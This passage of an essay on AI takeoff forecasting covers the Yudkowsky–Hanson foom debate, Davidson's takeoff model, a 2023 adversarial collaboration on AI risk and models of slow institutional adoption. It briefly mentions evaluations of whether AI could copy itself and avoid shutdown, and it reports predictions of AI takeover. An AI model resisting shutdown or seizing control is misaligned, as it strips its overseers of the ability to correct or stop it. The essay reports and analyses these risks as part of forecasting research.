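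Since GPT-3, Yudkowsky has both claimed victory in the debate and changed his mind. In conversations with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, published in 2021 and 2022, he said that Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for many specific domains. GPT-3 had a simpler design and generalised more widely than even Yudkowsky had argued it would. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that a search of the debate found no clear statement of the prediction he remembered making.

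He also told Ngo that recent results had relied on huge amounts of compute because of the researchers' cognitive limits, not because computer science requires it. That could be true, but it is hard to test while all the researchers are human. Around the same time, he said he could now imagine developers reaching somewhat superhuman AI by scaling alone, without the recursive self-improvement he had once thought necessary. He could also imagine people living with such systems for a while before any foom. By 2023 he was calling for an international ban on very large clusters of AI chips, a policy that makes most sense if compute matters a great deal.

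### Progress or relabelling

The best argument that the models were progress is that people can find out where a model went wrong. Scoring the 2008 debate meant searching about 700 pages for predictions, and readers still disputed the result. One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* would have postponed judgment on most of the questions because neither man thought the decisive period had begun. Davidson's report took three years to check, and its largest error was in one number, the growth rate of software efficiency.

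Davidson's exchange with his reviewer Trent Kannegieter is a good test of this argument. The model let Kannegieter express their disagreement about λ in years, and the two came closer on investment and new talent. In a reply to *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)*, Kannegieter also explained that to change his mind about training data, AI-generated data would have to stay true to the world in each example and reproduce the overall distribution of real examples. Both conditions are testable. The model helped them settle the side issues, but it has no input for data, so it couldn't represent one of their main remaining disagreements.

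The opposing argument is that researchers can spend years on a parameter that is nobody's crux. Hanson and Yudkowsky could each accept the value of r that the other favours and keep his own conclusion. If researchers proved that r is 3, Hanson could still expect software to improve explosively in dozens of companies at once, since his argument depends on leaks and trade. Yudkowsky could respond to an r of 0.5 by saying that the figure describes human engineers and is weak evidence about a mind that redesigns itself.

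That is a serious problem for the claim that r restates their disagreement. It is a smaller problem for the models, because Davidson and his critics were mostly asking a different question, how fast AI as a whole would advance. Even people who ask that question and use the same model can disagree. Kokotajlo and Lifland have used the same equations since 2025 and still give different dates.

Hanson still disagrees with people on Yudkowsky's side. In July 2024 he debated Liron Shapira, who wanted to resume the 2008 argument in light of recent AI. They discussed economic doubling times, culture, brain size and human evolution, all topics from 2008. Shapira wrote afterwards in *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk* that he put his own probability of doom at about 50% and Hanson's at below 1%. He thought they had found some of their cruxes but by no means all.

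### When people look for cruxes together

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an experiment that directly tested whether finding cruxes brings people closer to agreement. It took place in April and May 2023 with 22 participants, 11 worried about AI and 11 sceptical. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The worried participants were all domain experts, referred by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

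The sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Their main task was to find questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
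|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Many participants said the project's arguments weren't the reason for their changes. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result either, since each group could summarise the other's case well.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do dangerous things such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The organisers expected the answer to a top question like this to close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability, which takeoff modellers spend much of their time on, did not look like strong cruxes.

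A little probability theory explains part of this. A person's current estimate is an average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. So

estimate after "yes" ≤ current estimate ÷ probability of "yes"

Learning a parameter's value can change a confident sceptic's estimate a lot only if the sceptic thought that value very unlikely. If a sceptic's estimate is 0.12% and they give a question a 10% chance of "yes", a "yes" can raise the estimate to at most 1.2%. To reach 20%, they would have to give "yes" no more than a 0.6% chance. The same limit applies to r. In 2008, Hanson put the chance of a sudden foom below 1%. If he had also thought r was as likely as not to be above 1, proof that it was would have raised his estimate to 2% at most.

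Both groups thought something like full cognitive automation would probably arrive this century, but they differed by about four hundred years on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The concerned group's median date for displacement was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics expected a long tail of tasks to keep needing people, which σ could represent. Others stressed physical abilities, which most takeoff models treat only indirectly.

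The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps, while the concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. This is recognisably the same disagreement as in 2008 about which past cases count. One reader suggested that people who predict a break with history need longer arguments simply because they have to explain the break.

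The journal *Risk Analysis* later published the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025). The study had few participants, and they debated catastrophe, not research speed. METR's August 2025 survey suggests that forecasters disagree less about research speed. The experts' median probability of a threefold acceleration was 2.5 times the superforecasters'. In the earlier study, the two groups' probabilities of catastrophe differed by a factor of almost 170, though the people and questions were different.

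New measurements may also move people further than debate does. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and Kokotajlo were not the only ones to revise their forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Christiano, who had defended slow takeoff in 2018, now predicts very rapid progress very soon. He thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause. These people already thought that faster AI research would be important evidence, so the report could change their minds in a way that it couldn't change Hanson's. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, had argued in September that no explosion was imminent, and the economist Noah Smith has come to doubt that the explosion is the right thing to argue about, as Smith (2026) explains in *Does it really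 matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*

### Can a takeoff model include slow institutions?

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three claims that people often accept together, that AI will soon automate AI research, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that it will then transform the world very fast. Takeoff models mostly concern the first two. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) focus on the third in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than progress in capabilities will.

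Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to go through years of clinical trials. People who expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases tend to ignore the trials, and sceptics tend to mention them and go no further. Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether regulators and researchers could make the trials faster. Two of them had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are, which did not mean its impact would be small.

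A modeller can express much of this with one more equation. Let a be the share of tasks AI can do, u the share it actually does, and κ the speed at which organisations close the gap:

du/dt = κ · (a − u)

Suppose that a and u both start at 20%, that organisations close about a quarter of the gap each year (κ = 0.28), and that a rises steadily to 100% over three years. Then u reaches 95% after about 11.5 years. If the takeoff were instant, with AI able to do everything from the first day, u would reach 95% after 9.9 years, only 1.6 years sooner. Doubling κ while keeping the three-year takeoff would save almost five years. On these assumptions, Kapoor and colleagues are right that the speed of organisations matters more than the speed of the takeoff.

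κ is the hardest parameter to model. Davidson's distinction between what AI can do and what people use it for already leaves room for slow adoption, but keeping κ fixed means assuming that institutions never change. People who expect superintelligence to overcome obstacles easily think κ would rise steeply with a. Kapoor and colleagues think κ depends on institutions that people can reform, and they have founded a research organisation to study how to reform them. Data on past technologies could provide a starting value for κ but could not show how it would respond to AI far more capable than any so far.

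Slow adoption also needn't slow AI research, because a laboratory can use its own systems without waiting for hospitals or regulators. Kapoor and colleagues have a separate reason to doubt a quick explosion in AI research. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and in their first tests expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents produced. Takeoff models can represent that objection as a share of research tasks that AI can't yet do, combined with a low σ. Someone who expects AI to learn those tasks could accept their argument about slow adoption and still expect a software intelligence explosion inside a single company.
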